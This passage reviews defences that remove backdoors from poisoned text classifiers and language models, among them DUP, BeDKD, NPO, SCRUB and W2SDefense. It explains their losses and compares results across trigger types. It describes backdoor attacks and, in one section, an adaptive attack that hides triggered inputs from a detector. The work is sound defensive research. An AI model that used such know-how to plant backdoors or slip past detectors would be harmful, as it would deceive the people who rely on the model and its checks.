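| Certain of world news (target class) | ∞ | 0.02 |

The objective gives the main model a better score for labelling the article business than for labelling it sport, the correct class. A backdoored model often retains some evidence of the true class, and here it gives sport three times the probability of business. The divergence loss rewards the main model for moving away from that evidence as well as from the attack.

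The last row of the table also shows that a large $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. The divergence becomes infinite if the main model gives zero probability to any class that has nonzero probability in the reference, even if the main model still gives the attacker's answer. So a defender should monitor the probability of the target class directly.

Training climbs from wherever the main model starts, so it may not reach the highest maximum. Suppose the main model is a copy of the reference and a small nudge lowers its logit for world news. Sport then has three times the probability of business in the main model too, and with either divergence its logit initially rises three times as fast as business's. Sport's lead keeps growing, and if the logits can move freely, the model ends up predicting sport, even though business would give a higher value of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p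 \,\|\, r)$. If the main model instead starts from $p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, maximising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ leads to business.

A main model copied from the reference tends to fall back on the reference's second choice, and the defence works best if that choice is right. Huo and Wolter (2025), in their work on *NT-ML*, a defence for image classifiers, found that it usually was. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, the true class was among the top two predictions for more than 80% of poisoned images.

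That model was trained on a full, mostly clean dataset. A new reference model trained only on flagged inputs may have learned little except the trigger, so its second most likely output could be close to arbitrary.

With two classes, the problem doesn't arise for triggered inputs from outside the target class. If the reference gives a negative review containing "cf" a probability of 0.98 for "positive" and 0.02 for "negative", $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ reaches its maximum of 3.91 when the main model is certain of the correct label, "negative". A test on a two-class task therefore can't show whether a defence would make the model choose the wrong class for such inputs when there are more than two classes.

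### Gradient ascent on the attacker's labels

Anti-Backdoor Learning uses gradient ascent on the attacker's labels instead of a reference. If the attacker's label is $t$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = t]$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. This is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ for a reference that is completely certain of the target class.

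The two methods are therefore almost the same when the reference is very confident, but they differ at the start. For a main model that gives $(0.98, 0.015, 0.005)$, gradient ascent has small gradients of −0.02, 0.015 and 0.005, and it always lowers the attacker's class. The divergence loss has zero gradient if the reference makes the same prediction. Gradient ascent also raises the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, without subtracting the reference's evidence for the true class.

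Without the original labels, a defender can use the compromised model's top prediction for each flagged input instead. A reference model adds most when its full probability distribution contains information that the top prediction doesn't. But the divergence loss pushes the main model away from the whole distribution, including the part that indicates the true class.

The loss that gradient ascent maximises has no upper limit either, which makes the method hard to control. Kurmanji and colleagues tested it with a weight of $\beta$ on the ordinary loss for retained data and $1-\beta$ on the ascent term. They used $\beta = 0.95$ in small experiments and $\beta = 0.9999$ in large ones, because smaller values soon made training explode.

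Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this failure in language models and called it "catastrophic collapse". The model's general ability quickly drops to almost nothing and its answers become gibberish. The paper attributes the collapse to the push described above, which continues at full strength after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

Their alternative, NPO, uses a frozen copy of the original model to decide how strongly to push. For an unwanted answer $y$ with probabilities $p_y$ in the main model and $r_y$ in the reference, the loss is

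$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_y}{r_y}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where this $\beta$ controls how quickly the push weakens. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,p_y^{\beta}}{p_y^{\beta} + r_y^{\beta}}.$$

When the main model is an exact copy of the reference model, $w = 1$, so NPO starts with the same gradient as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$ and $r_y = 0.98$, the weight falls to 0.19 when $p_y$ reaches 0.10, and to 0.02 when it reaches 0.01. The NPO loss can't go below zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

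Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic regression model, gradient ascent moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO's distance grows only logarithmically. They also tested both methods on a language model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. When it had to forget 10%, only NPO combined with a loss on the retained data achieved meaningful forgetting and kept most of the model's general ability.

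They also measured the KL divergence between each model and the original on the data to be forgotten. It grew extremely large with gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value with NPO, which gave better results. They conclude from this that a larger divergence isn't necessarily better, and that KL divergence may be a poor thing to maximise when unlearning in language models.

Using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ gives little protection here, even though this divergence has an upper limit. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. If the reference model gives the least likely token a probability of $10^{-12}$, the limit is about 27.6, and the main model reaches it by producing that token with certainty.

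These experiments concern forgotten facts, not backdoors, and a classifier doesn't generate text, so it can't lose fluency. But NPO could be used to remove backdoors with little change, because a defender can set $y$ to the attacker's label or the reference model's top prediction. The reference model's probability for $y$ would then control how strongly training pushes the main model away from $y$, and its other probabilities would not affect the direction.

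### Limiting how far the model can move

A defender who keeps the divergence loss can limit it in several ways. The effects described here follow from the formulas.

One option is to stop counting the divergence above a fixed cap. With a cap of 4 on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$, the main model would score the same on the football article whether it was certain of sport or certain of business, because both divergences exceed 4. The objective would no longer favour the wrong answer, but it wouldn't favour the right one either. With a cap of 2 on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$, the objective would stop pushing down the target class's probability once it reached about 12%, if the other two classes shared the rest equally.

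The right cap depends on the reference. In the two-class example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ never rises above 3.91, so a cap of 4 would have no effect. The defender can avoid this problem with a margin on the logits, penalising the main model only until the target class's logit is a chosen amount below the highest other logit. To do this, the defender must either know the target class or treat the reference's top prediction as the target.

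Another possibility is to replace KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m = (p+r)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in $p$ and $r$ and is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. For the football article, it is 0.65 if the main model is certain of sport and 0.68 if it is certain of business. The wrong answer still scores higher, but by much less than with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$. The gradient is still zero if the main model is an exact copy of the reference model.

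Raising the temperature also narrows the gap. At $T = 4$ the reference's probabilities become about $(0.618, 0.217, 0.165)$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ falls from 4.20 to 1.53 for certainty in sport and from 5.30 to 1.80 for certainty in business. Certainty in business gives the larger divergence at any temperature, because business remains the reference's least likely class.

A higher temperature can also help a copied model start to diverge from the reference when the reference is almost certain. Suppose a two-class reference gives the target class a probability of 99.99%, and the main model's logit for that class is 0.1 lower. The gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ with respect to that logit is about 0.00001 in size at $T = 1$ and about 0.0005 at $T = 4$, which is still small but about fifty times larger.

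### Alternating steps in SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues control the process through the order of training. Their method, SCRUB, divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. In the notation used above, SCRUB minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)\big].$$

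On the retain set, the student both imitates the teacher and learns from the true labels. A backdoor defender would use the flagged set as the forget set.

When Kurmanji and colleagues tried to optimise all three terms together, the loss oscillated, because moving towards the teacher on some examples interfered with moving away from it on others. SCRUB therefore alternates between them:

1. It trains for one epoch on the forget set, maximising the divergence.
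2. It trains for one epoch on the retain set, minimising the imitation and cross-entropy terms.
3. After a set number of rounds it stops using the forget set, and in most set-ups where the retained data need more repair it continues on the retain set alone.

SCRUB uses few forgetting epochs. It used two epochs on the forget set and three on the retain set to make a ResNet forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, and five of each to forget selected examples. Kurmanji and colleagues also chose different batch sizes for the two sets, because a larger batch means fewer updates per epoch. They found it crucial to lower the learning rate during training, and they still list instability and difficult tuning among the method's limitations.

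Alternation gives the model regular chances to recover, but it doesn't bound $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$. The divergence stays under control because the forgetting steps stop early. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), which tests whether unlearning methods can repair models trained on manipulated data, used SCRUB's forgetting step in only the first 200 of 1,000 steps. It also lowered the learning rate because the original one made training unstable. It describes the forgetting step as gradient ascent on the labels instead of divergence from a teacher, which makes little difference when the teacher is very confident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the original KL version as one of its unlearning baselines, alongside gradient ascent and NPO.

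One of the tasks Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB for resembles backdoor removal. They swapped the labels of some examples from two classes, trained a model on the result, and then tried to stop it confusing the two classes. The forget set contained exactly the mislabelled examples, and the retain set contained all the other training data. A backdoor defender usually has neither advantage, because their detector is imperfect and they may have only a small clean set.

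### Giving the model an answer to move towards

A replacement label or distribution gives the main model a specific target, unlike the divergence loss. If $q$ is the replacement distribution and $p$ is the main model's distribution, the defender minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, whose gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - q_i$. The gradient is zero when $p$ matches $q$, so training then stops changing the logits.

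Training towards a replacement distribution gives the main model a useful gradient even when it starts as a copy of the reference model, where the divergence loss has zero gradient. Suppose the replacement for the football article is $q = (0.03, 0.95, 0.02)$, and the main model still predicts $(0.98, 0.015, 0.005)$. The gradients with respect to the logits are 0.95, −0.935 and −0.015, so the first step strongly lowers the logit for world news and raises the one for sport.

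Finding a good replacement is difficult. A defender who knows the trigger can use the compromised model's predictions for the same input with the trigger removed, as *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* does. Its training adds a second KL term of equal weight to keep the student close to the frozen model on clean inputs.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could train the model towards a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. This removes the attacker's answer but doesn't restore the true one. In a small classification experiment by Zhang and colleagues, assigning random labels to the data to be forgotten gave the model no useful target. It was the only method compared that didn't come close within 1,200 steps to matching a model retrained without those data.

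The attack reference may offer a better replacement distribution. Removing the target class from $(0.98, 0.015, 0.005)$ and rescaling the other two probabilities gives 0.75 for sport and 0.25 for business. Using $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$ as the replacement would lower the probability of the attacker's class and keep the reference's evidence for the true class. But if the flagged input were clean, the replacement would give the correct class zero probability.

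Huo and Wolter's method, NT-ML (non-target training and mutual learning), uses rescaled probabilities of this kind but doesn't push the model away from anything. "Target" here means the label an example has in the dataset, whether right or wrong. The method has no flagged set. It first trains a model normally on the poisoned data. It then trains a second model on every example to match the first model's probabilities for all classes except the labelled one, with each model's probabilities rescaled to add up to one over those classes.

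The loss leaves out the logit of the labelled class, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's target class. The second model therefore learns from the first model's ranking of the other classes, and nothing directly lowers the target class's logit. The loss can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, through weights that the classes share.

The results fit this reading. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, non-target training alone reduced the average ASR from 94.4% to 78.3% and average clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between attacks. ASR fell from 99.2% to 96.7% for BPP, which makes faint changes to an image's colours, and from 100% to 45.9% for one clean-label attack. When Huo and Wolter kept all the classes in the first model's predictions, the poisoned images did not move closer to their true classes in the network's internal features. Leaving out the labelled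 class therefore seems to matter, but it isn't enough to remove a backdoor.

Most of the removal happens in the mutual-learning stage, which uses clean data. The second model learns from the true labels and from the first model's predictions, while the first learns to match the second's internal features. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the second model's average ASR on CIFAR-10 dropped to 3.3%. Its clean accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.1% before the defence.

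Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data reduced the average ASR to 13.2%, so clean data alone can account for a large part of the improvement. However, NT-ML had higher recovered accuracy (74.3%) than fine-tuning (67.7%). These recovery figures seem to include triggered images that already belonged to the target class, since even the undefended models scored at least 10%.

The average recovery also hides a weak result for Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers. NT-ML lowered its ASR to 3.6%, but the model classified only 43.7% of the triggered images correctly. Huo and Wolter suggest that the reflections themselves make the images hard to recognise. If so, the model would still misclassify many of them even if the backdoor were completely removed.

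## Does diverging from the reference remove backdoors without lowering clean accuracy?

In tests on text classifiers, two language-model defences, DUP and BeDKD, removed nearly all of the backdoor by training the model to diverge from a frozen copy of the compromised model. Clean accuracy barely changed in small models but fell by an average of 8 percentage points in one of the two larger ones. Both defences use this frozen copy as the attack reference, so the results don't show how well a newly trained or early-stopped reference would work.

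### How DUP flags triggered inputs

The detector in DUP, the defence by Hu and colleagues, compares an input's features with those of a few clean, labelled examples. Features are the list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces from the text. In the first layer of BERT, an early and fairly small language model, the features of clean and triggered film reviews overlap heavily. By the fifth layer they form separate clusters, and a detector can use this separation.

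DUP's detector first picks the three layers in which the classes of the clean examples separate most clearly. In each chosen layer, it takes the difference $d$ between the input's features and the average for the clean examples. The Mahalanobis distance is then

$$\sqrt{d^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,d}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the clean features vary in each direction. A shift of a given size counts more in directions where these features vary less.

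A second score measures how the features change from one layer to the next. The detector puts these changes into the rows of a matrix and calculates its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which show how strongly the changes line up along different directions. The spectral score is

$$S(x) = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The spectral score is close to 1 when nearly all the changes are along a single direction, which Hu and colleagues regard as a likely effect of a trigger. The detector puts the distance and the spectral score on a common scale, then combines them with weights of 90% and 10%. It flags any input whose combined score is above a threshold that about 5% of clean validation examples exceed.

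Adding the spectral score usually makes little difference to AUC, the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one. In 11 of Hu and colleagues' 12 tests on film reviews, it changed the AUC by less than 1.5 percentage points. In the other test, which used BART, another small language model, with a rare word as the trigger, it raised the AUC from 85.7% to 99.3%.

The detector's error rates are low on average but vary widely between attacks. In BERT, it caught every review with a rare-word or fixed-sentence trigger, but missed 32% of those rewritten in a biblical style and 44% of those with a particular sentence structure. It also missed 32% of the rare-word triggers in one of the larger models.

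An appendix to the extended version of Hu and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of false acceptance and false rejection. A false rejection must be a clean input that the detector flags, because they tune the threshold on clean examples alone to reach a false rejection rate of 5%.

### Training a copy with adapters

To save memory and computing time, DUP trains the student, its copy of the frozen reference, with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a trainable correction:

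$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Many matrices in BERT have 768 rows and 768 columns. For a $W$ of this size, $B$ has 768 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 768 columns. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 32 and $\alpha$ to 64. The two small matrices, together called an adapter, then contain 49,152 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W$.

LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of the reference, and the divergence loss has zero gradient at that point. DUP's divergence loss uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, R)$, the direction of KL divergence that has an upper limit.

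### Attack success and clean accuracy

Hu and colleagues tested backdoor removal on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used four attacks, each of which poisoned 20% of the training data and had "positive" as the target class. The models were BERT, BART, and two larger ones, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with about 3 billion parameters each. The first table shows the ASR before and after DUP.

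| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 100 → 1.64% | 100 → 3.84% | 99.89 → 1.43% | 100 → 0.22% |
| Fixed sentence (AddSent) | 100 → 0.22% | 100 → 2.19% | 100 → 0.00% | 100 → 0.00% |
| Biblical style | 81.69 → 5.81% | 99.78 → 3.18% | 99.89 → 0.00% | 99.56 → 0.00% |
| Sentence structure | 89.69 → 5.48% | 96.71 → 1.21% | 99.34 → 0.66% | 96.49 → 0.00% |

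DUP reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 1.6%. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, it can unlearn a backdoor without finding every poisoned example. In BERT, the detector missed 44% of the reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, but the ASR still fell to 5.48%.

The main results table in the paper gives clean accuracy only after the defence, so it doesn't show how much the defence lowers it. Hu and colleagues report the undefended models' accuracy in the extended version. The second table combines the two sets of figures.

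| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 90.72 → 88.96% | 90.12 → 91.27% | 94.95 → 91.98% | 94.23 → 91.21% |
| Fixed sentence (AddSent) | 90.28 → 90.17% | 93.08 → 90.94% | 94.12 → 90.06% | 95.66 → 83.53% |
| Biblical style | 89.90 → 90.06% | 92.97 → 91.71% | 94.84 → 90.61% | 95.28 → 87.26% |
| Sentence structure | 90.39 → 89.13% | 91.93 → 90.55% | 91.76 → 90.23% | 93.85 → 83.96% |
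| Average change (points) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −8.3 |

BERT and BART lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy on average, while Qwen lost over eight. With the fixed-sentence trigger, Qwen's error rate on clean reviews rose from 4.3% to 16.5%. Qwen was more accurate than BERT under all four attacks before the defence, but less accurate under three of them afterwards.

The detector's mistakes don't explain the difference. In the fixed-sentence test, it wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean reviews for Qwen, 6.3% for BART and 7.6% for LLaMA, and it caught every triggered review for Qwen. The reference model's confidence may have played a part. The upper limit of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, R)$ rises as the reference gives less probability to its least likely class, so with a more confident reference, the divergence loss can outweigh a larger drop in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues didn't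 test this explanation, and different weights for the two losses might have worked better for Qwen.

Hu and colleagues compared DUP with three other defences. DUP had the lowest ASR in all 16 tests and the highest clean accuracy in 11. In the other five tests, all on LLaMA and Qwen, the defences with higher clean accuracy left much of the backdoor in place. For example, TextGuard kept LLaMA's accuracy at 93.2% against the biblical-style attack, but the ASR stayed at 96.8%.

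DUP's published algorithm trains the student on inputs that the detector flags while the model is in use, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of triggered inputs for the final test. If the training and test inputs overlap, the reported ASR partly measures how well the student learned its own training examples.

### An ASR of zero can hide errors

DUP reduced the ASR to exactly zero in five of the 16 tests. This is lower than expected even for a classifier without a backdoor, because ordinary mistakes usually keep the ASR above zero.

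After DUP, Qwen misclassified about 300 of the roughly 1,800 clean reviews in the fixed-sentence test. If those errors were split evenly between the classes, it would have labelled about 150 negative reviews positive. But when the trigger was present, it labelled no negative reviews positive.

Two explanations are possible. The student may have become biased towards "negative" in general, so that nearly all its errors are positive reviews labelled negative. It would then get about a third of positive reviews wrong. Or the trigger may still control the output, but now produce "negative" instead of "positive". The divergence loss could cause either problem, because the reference labels triggered reviews "positive" and "negative" is the only other class.

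Accuracy on triggered positive reviews and clean accuracy for each class would show whether either explanation is right. Hu and colleagues don't report these or recovered accuracy.

A two-class test also can't show whether the student moves to the wrong class when it has several to choose from. Hu and colleagues had a suitable dataset in AG's News, whose articles are labelled as world news, sport, business, or science and technology. Their detector averaged an AUC of 98.4% on it, but they didn't test the removal step there.

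### Removing one part of the loss at a time

To test whether both losses are necessary, Hu and colleagues trained BERT with each one removed in turn. Without the preservation loss, the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy dropped so far that the model was unusable. Without the divergence loss, clean accuracy stayed high, but the ASR hardly changed.

The first result is consistent with the divergence loss, which doesn't reward correct answers. It also shows that a student copied from the reference can start changing without the preservation loss, even though its initial gradient should be zero. Dropout is a likely cause. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the student's predictions would differ slightly from the reference's from the start.

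The second result is stronger evidence for the divergence loss, because it shows that the clean examples alone didn't remove the backdoor. But only the student's adapters were trained, and Hu and colleagues argue that adapters have a limited ability to remove deeply embedded backdoors. The ablation doesn't show how well ordinary training of all the weights on the same clean data would have worked. It also doesn't compare the divergence loss with gradient ascent on the reference's top prediction, which would be simpler.

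Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of each loss from 1 to 5, again with BERT. Increasing the weight on the divergence loss reduced the ASR, and increasing the weight on the preservation loss raised clean accuracy. They describe the results as stable over this range. They didn't report this test for Qwen, where the balance between the two losses seems to matter most.

### Hiding triggered inputs from the detector

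An attacker who knows about DUP can try to make triggered inputs look normal inside the model. Hu and colleagues simulated this by adding a term to the attacker's training loss that penalises the distance in every layer between the features of poisoned examples and those of clean target-class examples. They gave the term a weight of 250 so that it would have a strong effect. The tests used BERT and SST-2.

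| Trigger | ASR, ordinary attack | ASR, hidden attack | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, hidden attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word | 1.64% | 3.51% | 88.96% | 89.62% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.22% | 0.00% | 90.17% | 89.62% |
| Biblical style | 5.81% | 12.28% | 90.06% | 90.94% |
| Sentence structure | 5.48% | 8.44% | 89.13% | 86.49% |

All figures are for the model after DUP. The average ASR nearly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.1%, and the biblical-style attack succeeded more than twice as often, but DUP still removed most of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues credit the spectral score, which can still detect unusual changes between layers when the features themselves are close to normal. But they don't give the detector's error rates for the hidden attacks, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise in ASR came from missed inputs. The attack also targets only the detector and does nothing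 to make the backdoor harder to unlearn once the defender has flagged some triggered inputs.

### BeDKD: finding poisoned examples with flipped labels

*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for someone who has the poisoned training data, including the attacker's false labels, and a small set of clean examples. In most tests, the clean set had 320 examples per class. The defender first trains a model on the poisoned data, so the model learns the backdoor.

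To find poisoned examples, BeDKD copies this model and spoils the copy's ability to do the ordinary task. It trains the copy for 20 epochs on the clean examples with their labels swapped, so positive reviews are labeled negative and vice versa. None of these examples contains the trigger, so the copy can learn the wrong answers for ordinary reviews without losing the link between the trigger and the target class.

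But flipped labels alone also damage the backdoor, so BeDKD gives them only 30% of the weight in the loss. The other 70% goes to keeping the copy's predictions and final features close to those of the original poisoned model. Across six attacks on SST-2, adding this second part cut the average share of poisoned examples that the detector missed from about 62% to 21%, and the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged from about 14% to 1%.

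The detector then compares the two models' probabilities for each training example and flags the example if the average difference across classes is less than 0.1. Suppose the original model gives an ordinary positive review a 99% probability of being positive, and the spoiled copy gives it 10%. The difference is 0.89 for both classes, so the detector treats the review as clean. For a negative review with the trigger, the two models might give "positive" probabilities of 99% and 97%. The difference is 0.02, so the detector flags the review.

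The spoiled copy shows the attacker's behaviour but gives mostly wrong answers on clean inputs, so if it were the attack reference, the main model would lose little by diverging from it on a clean review flagged by mistake. But BeDKD uses the copy only for flagging. For the removal step, it freezes the original poisoned model and uses that as the attack reference, as DUP does.

### Alternating imitation and divergence

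BeDKD's main model also starts as a copy of the poisoned model. Each of the 50 epochs has two parts, which Wu and colleagues call trust distillation and punish distillation. The first trains the main model on clean examples to predict the true labels and to match the reference's predictions and final features. The second uses 32 flagged examples and reverses the sign of the same loss:

$$-\Big[0.3\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y') + 0.7\Big(-\sum_k r_k \log p_k + \|h_M - h_R\|^2\Big)\Big].$$

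Here $p$ and $r$ are the probabilities from the main model and the reference, $y'$ is the attacker's label, and $h_M$ and $h_R$ are the two models' last-layer features. The first term is gradient ascent on the attacker's label, and the last pushes these features apart. The middle term equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ plus a constant, because the reference is frozen. BeDKD therefore maximises KL divergence in the direction with no upper limit, whereas DUP uses the other direction.

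None of the three terms has a limit, so clean accuracy depends on the imitation steps. Kurmanji and colleagues' SCRUB alternates similarly but stops the forgetting steps early, while BeDKD continues them for all 50 epochs. BeDKD uses far fewer flagged examples than clean ones, which probably helps limit the divergence.

Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT with SST-2, AG's News, and OLID, a set of posts labelled offensive or not offensive. The table gives averages over the six attacks. The last column shows how applying BeDKD to a model without a backdoor affected its clean accuracy.

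| Dataset | Classes | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 2 | 96.0 → 1.8% | 90.0 → 90.5% | 92.0 → 91.1% |
| OLID | 2 | 97.8 → 1.3% | 80.2 → 82.1% | 82.8 → 81.4% |
| AG's News | 4 | 99.2 → 0.8% | 93.6 → 93.6% | 94.0 → 92.9% |

Average clean accuracy rose on SST-2 and OLID partly because some attacks had lowered it before BeDKD was applied. In an attack that uses a chatbot to rephrase the poisoned reviews, the undefended SST-2 model scored 83.1% on clean reviews, and BeDKD raised this to 90.3%. Excluding that attack, average clean accuracy on SST-2 fell by about 0.8 percentage points. It fell by a similar amount, 0.9 to 1.4 points, in models without a backdoor.

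The AG's News results are the most relevant to the problem of wrong answers because that dataset has four classes. BeDKD reduced the ASR to 2.3% or less for every attack on AG's News. But Wu and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy, so some triggered articles may have moved from the target class, sport, to another wrong class. Their plot shows triggered inputs returning to their true class's cluster, but only for SST-2.

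### How much clean data the defence needs

The balance between clean and flagged examples affects BeDKD's results. Wu and colleagues kept the number of flagged examples at 32 and varied the number of clean ones. For an SST-2 attack that rewrites reviews as poetry, the results were:

| Clean examples per class | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| 160 | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| 320 | 4.9% | 90.6% |
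| 640 | 10.1% | 90.7% |

More clean data improved accuracy but also preserved more of the backdoor. Imitating a poisoned reference preserves both the backdoor and performance on the ordinary task if the forgetting steps are too weak to counter the imitation. When Wu and colleagues used only ordinary distillation from the poisoned model, the average attack success rate on SST-2 stayed at 92.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data equal to 20% of the training set left it at 66.5%.

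The flagging step helped even without the full removal method. When Wu and colleagues added it to ordinary fine-tuning, the average ASR fell to 24.4%, and with ordinary distillation it fell to 43.3%. The full alternating method reached 1.8%. This comparison supports using flagged examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term, because the forgetting steps also push against the attacker's labels and pull the features apart.

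The clean examples don't have to come from the same dataset. For OLID, Wu and colleagues replaced them with examples from another hate-speech dataset, and the average ASR fell to 1.0% while clean accuracy dropped from 82.1% to 81.7%. With text generated by GPT-4o, the ASR was 1.5% and clean accuracy was 79.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest the generated texts were too repetitive.

BeDKD also worked when the attacker poisoned less of the data. With 5% of the OLID training data poisoned, the average ASR after the defence was 1.3%, about the same as with 10%. DUP's removal tests all used a poisoning rate of 20%.

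### Imitating a small clean teacher

W2SDefense reaches a similar goal without maximising a divergence. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a clean BERT model with about 110 million parameters and use it to teach a backdoored model with 7 or 8 billion. They train only LoRA adapters on the large model, using clean examples to minimise three losses: cross-entropy with the true labels, the KL divergence from the small teacher's predictions, and the distance between the two models' final features.

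The defender doesn't need any poisoned examples, so the method doesn't use a detector or a set of flagged examples. The defender does need a trustworthy small model and enough clean data to train that model well.

Zhao and colleagues tested three attacks on each of three large models: LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data with LoRA alone. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations.

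| Dataset | ASR, LoRA alone | ASR, W2SDefense | Accuracy, LoRA alone | Accuracy, W2SDefense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 69.4% | 10.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| AG's News (4 classes) | 92.2% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

W2SDefense kept more of the larger models' clean accuracy than DUP did, but it removed less of the backdoor. It was weakest on AG's News when the trigger was a sentence structure, leaving an ASR of 46.8% for Vicuna and 37.6% for LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be harder to unlearn in tasks with several classes.

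These results aren't directly comparable with DUP's because the models, attacks, amounts of clean data and accuracy baselines differ. W2SDefense's baseline is a model already fine-tuned on clean data, while DUP's is the backdoored model as the user received it.

Imitating the teacher's predictions contributed little. For the fixed-sentence attack on SST-2, cross-entropy and KL imitation left an ASR of 69% to 91%, while cross-entropy and feature alignment reduced it to between 5% and 33%. The teacher's predictions on clean reviews are probably similar to the large model's own, so matching them does little to change how the large model responds to the trigger.

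Wu and colleagues compared W2SDefense with BeDKD on BERT. W2SDefense had an average ASR of 27.3% on SST-2 and 17.6% on OLID, while BeDKD's was less than 2% on both. Clean accuracy on these datasets was within about 2.5 points of BeDKD's. The ASR gap was much smaller on AG's News, where W2SDefense had 3.3% and BeDKD 0.8%.

The comparison gave the two methods different data. BeDKD had 32 probable examples of the attack, while W2SDefense had none. W2SDefense's clean data came from other datasets on SST-2 and OLID. On AG's News, where it came close to BeDKD, its 8,000 clean examples came from the same dataset. W2SDefense was also designed for a small teacher and a much larger student, and the test didn't use it that way.

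### From classifiers to models that write text

The divergence results come from models that choose between a few labels. DUP's largest models had about 3 billion parameters, and BeDKD's were the much smaller BERT-Large and RoBERTa. BeDKD reduced the ASR below 5% on both. Its largest drop in clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for RoBERTa with the poetry-style attack. DUP's greater losses on Qwen could mean the method is harder to control in larger models, but two models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from the effects of design or training settings.

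Zhao and colleagues tested W2SDefense on tasks where the model writes its answer. Using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they planted one backdoor that made the model summarise medical reports with a fixed reassuring phrase and another that made it answer "0" to mathematics problems. W2SDefense reduced the ASR to 0.2% for the summaries, from 95.6% with LoRA alone, and to about 3% for the mathematics. In sentiment classification, it reduced the ASR of a 14-billion-parameter model from 100% to 3.4%. Because W2SDefense trains a model to imitate a clean teacher, these results don't show that a large model can safely diverge from a poisoned one.

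A model that writes text could increase its divergence from the reference by producing nonsense, the kind of collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw with gradient ascent. No reported test of DUP or BeDKD checks for this.

DUP's detector would also need changes, because it picks layers by how well they separate the classes of clean examples, and a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed set of classes. BeDKD would need another way to flip labels, since an open question has many possible wrong answers.

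Attackers may also want output that varies more than a fixed phrase, such as computer code with a hidden security flaw. Both the correct output and the attacker's desired output would then differ for each prompt, so testers couldn't measure the ASR by counting one target answer.

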